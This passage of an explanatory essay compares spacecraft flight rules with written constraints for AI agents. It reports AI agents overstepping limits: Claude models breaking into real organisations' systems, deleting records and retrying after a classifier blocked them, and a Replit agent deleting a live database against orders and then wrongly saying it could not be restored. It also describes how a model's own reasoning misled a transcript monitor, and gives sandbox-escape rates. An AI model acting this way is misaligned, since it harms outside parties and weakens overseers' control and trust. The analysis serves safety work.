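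All ten models scored higher on ordinary accuracy than on the paired test. They missed some constraints that applied and followed others that didn't. Prompt changes that had seemed to help mostly stopped helping under paired scoring. An agent that follows constraints that don't apply can be as frustrating as a flight rule that is too broad.

### Whether agents ask first

An agent that can't infer a limit could ask about it. Nobody answered the agents' questions in the *AM-Bench* runs, but Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. For each run in which an agent asked something, they substituted that agent's average result on the complete version of the task. When constraints were missing, this raised the share of runs that respected every limit only from 4.7 to 9.4 percent.

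That small rise also shows roughly how often the agents asked. Runs with complete instructions respected the limits almost every time, so a rise of 4.7 points means the agents asked in at least about 5 percent of runs. They asked in no more than about 10 percent, because the new total was 9.4 percent. The same reasoning gives a range of roughly 30 to 50 percent when the goal was missing, if the tasks the agents asked about were of average difficulty. An agent can't start without a goal, but it can finish a task without noticing that a constraint is missing.

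How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, agents in one harness asked in 26.6 percent of runs, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 percent in the other three.

Agents do not always benefit from asking more often. *LHAW* (2026) removed information from long tasks and gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user. On one set of programming tasks, where a task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, the answers raised GPT-5.2's success rate by 22 percentage points to 91 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 79 percent and gained nothing. On a set of office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro used the tool in only 18 percent of trials but gained more per question than any other model on any set.

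*Asking What Matters* (2026) used 700 incomplete software tasks to estimate how much each category of missing information affected the result. It found that extra questions can take up the user's time without improving the outcome, and that irrelevant or unusable answers can cancel out whatever the agent learns.

Companies therefore have a reason to discourage questions, which can conflict with safety. Anthropic trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, one of which practised on early versions of the impossible tasks described above. The other did not, and its training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the impossible tasks a mistake, but it has not reported the separate effect of the penalty on questions.

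### Claude models outside their tests

Mythos 5 was one of the models in an incident where an unstated limit mattered. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. In September Anthropic added a fourth case and published an assessment of why the models behaved this way.

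In each test, a model had to retrieve secret text from a fictional target. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the test environment and left the connection open. None of the instructions specified which systems the model was allowed to access. This omission might not have mattered in a sealed environment, because everything the model could reach would have been part of the exercise.

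Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as the fictional target of an exercise. The model recognised that the company was real, but assumed that being able to reach it meant it was part of the exercise. It downloaded user data and deleted records. Anthropic later restarted the model from points partway through the transcript and added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The model then went ahead significantly less often, so a sentence about scope would probably have helped.

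Stating the constraint might not have been enough for Mythos 5, which harmed outside systems while repeatedly saying that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic attributes this to biased reasoning and recklessness, neither of which is simply a gap in the instructions.

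At first, in July, the company suggested that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it said that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models had written about their own beliefs. If the investigation had ended in July, the obvious remedy would have been to give models better information about their surroundings, but such information made little difference to Mythos 5.

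Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the new rules for such tests. Every prompt should state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries. Before every evaluation, testers should check the isolation and confirm that the task can be solved, because agents given an impossible task often look for a way around it. Software should monitor each run and end it if the model goes outside the stated scope.

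The prompt should also phrase its limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," which still applies if the connection is open. "You do not have internet access" describes the environment. If that description is wrong, the model has no rule to follow and has a reason to doubt that what it sees is real. The space station's docking rule was likewise phrased as an instruction, telling controllers to verify the position of the solar arrays.

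### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him the deletion could not be undone, but he restored the data.

Lemkin had stated the constraint clearly, so the agent did not have to infer it. But the software did not prevent an agent working on unfinished code from changing the data that the finished application used. Professional programmers commonly keep unfinished code away from that data, and Lemkin was using a product meant for people who might never have heard of this precaution.

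Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change any code. Separating the databases enforces the limit in software, the kind of remedy Lutz and Mikulski recommended when a mistake would have serious consequences. The planning mode lets users read a proposal before the agent acts on it.

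### What carries over from spacecraft

Replit's planning mode lets users object to a concrete plan, as Deep Space 1's operators did in March 1999. An agent asked to free disk space can list the files it would delete, and the user may notice last year's tax records among them. This works for short plans. An agent that takes hundreds of steps, choosing each in response to the last, can't list them all in advance, so people would have to review the steps that are hardest to undo.

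Recorded reasons help an agent as they help a flight controller. If the instruction file contains only a rule against altering the staging database on weekdays, an agent could obey it and still run a heavy test that severely slows the database during a demonstration. If the file also included the reason, that people use the database for weekday demonstrations, the agent could infer that it should not run the test then either.

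JPL's surprise reports depend on an operator noticing something odd. Nobody noticed the earliest of the Claude incidents, from January 2026, until August. However, agents leave detailed transcripts that a company can search. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 of them and missed that case. It then scanned roughly 481 million, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other incident as severe. A search like this finds only what somebody has thought to look for, so it can't replace user reports of unexpected behavior.

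Software checks also help, although agents test them harder than a command sequence would. Anthropic ran its auto-mode classifier on the transcripts of three incidents. The classifier would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of an internal research model's, possibly because that transcript looked like an ordinary security exercise. After a block, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action, which the classifier also blocked.

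Another of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts afterward, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. Flight-rule checkers also miss problems, but the command sequences they check don't include arguments for approval.

### Where the comparison breaks down

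A spacecraft accepts a fixed set of commands, so JPL's FRESH can clear most rules by looking for the commands they name. An agent that can write and run programs has many ways to delete a file. A rule that names the usual delete command would not cover a script that empties the file instead. The rule therefore has to specify the effect, and software has to recognise that effect before the program runs.

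The people who command a spacecraft also argue until they agree on one set of rules. The millions of people who use a general-purpose agent will never meet to do this. One user may want old emails deleted without being asked first, while another would be furious to lose any. OpenAI's changeable defaults are a reasonable response, but a default suits only the users who want what it does or know they can change it. Agents can also harm people who don't use them. A missing flight rule usually harms the mission itself, whereas the organisations that Claude broke into had no part in the tests.

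Models change much faster than spacecraft. In *Implicit Intelligence*, GPT-5 passed 44.9 percent of the scenarios, GPT-5.1 passed 20.5 percent, and GPT-5.2 passed 33.7 percent. Huang and colleagues found that switching harnesses raised one model's average success by 8.6 percentage points and lowered another's by 8.1. A line added to correct one model's habit may be useless or harmful with the next, but the line about the sales team would still be needed. Teams could keep corrections for a model's habits separate from lines like that one, and review them whenever they change models. Frequent changes also make any estimate of unseen gaps from past reports less reliable, because a new model makes different mistakes.

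Spacecraft teams have often learned from incidents that their missions survived, as Spirit's did. With AI agents, many copies of the same model can make the same mistake before anyone has written a rule against it. If an agent oversteps in one task out of 100,000 and people give it ten million tasks a day, it will overstep 100 times a day. Some of those errors will be harmless and provide early warnings, but one of them may be the first serious error. Developers therefore have to test for dangerous gaps in the rules, as spacecraft engineers do before launch, and keep the agent away from anything they can't risk losing.

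### How much a capable model can work out for itself

Much of this effort might be unnecessary if models become good enough at inferring what people want. A leading model has been trained on more engineering practice than any new flight controller has learned. It doesn't need a written rule to back up a database before changing its structure, and a library of every such precaution would be expensive to maintain and would make each task cost more. Gloaguen's results support leaving out general advice.

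Newer models also overstep less often on the same tests. Anthropic gave eight of its models tasks that tempted them to break out of a closed environment. Mythos 5 tried to break out in 59 percent of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15 percent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the two newer models did something severely harmful about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. The company warns that the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the results may not apply to real systems.

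Better reasoning can't supply a fact the model has never had, such as the presence of a hobby radio that interferes with spacesuits. A team's preferences are even harder to infer, since two competent teams with identical equipment may want different things. One might let its agent publish small corrections immediately, while the other requires a second person to read everything first because of a complaint three years ago.

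The experiments support both positions, because they tested constraints that an agent would have to find in different places:

| Where an agent could find the constraint | Result | Would a more capable model help? |
|---|---|---|
| In general knowledge | Most models in *The Model Says Walk* forgot that the car had to be at the car wash | Yes |
| In its surroundings | The best model in *Implicit Intelligence* met every requirement in 48.3 percent of scenarios | Yes, if it looks before acting |
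| Only in what people know or have written elsewhere | In *AM-Bench*, success fell from 76.5 percent to zero when the instructions omitted the limits | Mainly by asking better questions |

The last row is the least certain, because a more perceptive agent might have guessed some of the missing limits from the names of the tools. But the agents complied almost perfectly when the limits were stated, which suggests that their failures came more from a lack of information than from unwillingness.

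A project team can find out which of its rules an agent needs by removing one line from the instruction file and running the agent several times, in a safe copy of the project, on tasks where the line matters. The team then checks whether the agent breaks the rule. To catch an agent that is merely cautious, the team should also try tasks where the rule doesn't apply, as Li and colleagues did. If the agent behaves correctly in both cases, the line may be unnecessary for that model.

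A few clean runs are weak evidence that a rule is unnecessary, just as a few harmless waivers are. They might be enough to justify dropping a rule about formatting. If a rule protects a live database, the team should keep the written instruction and also enforce it with a permission.
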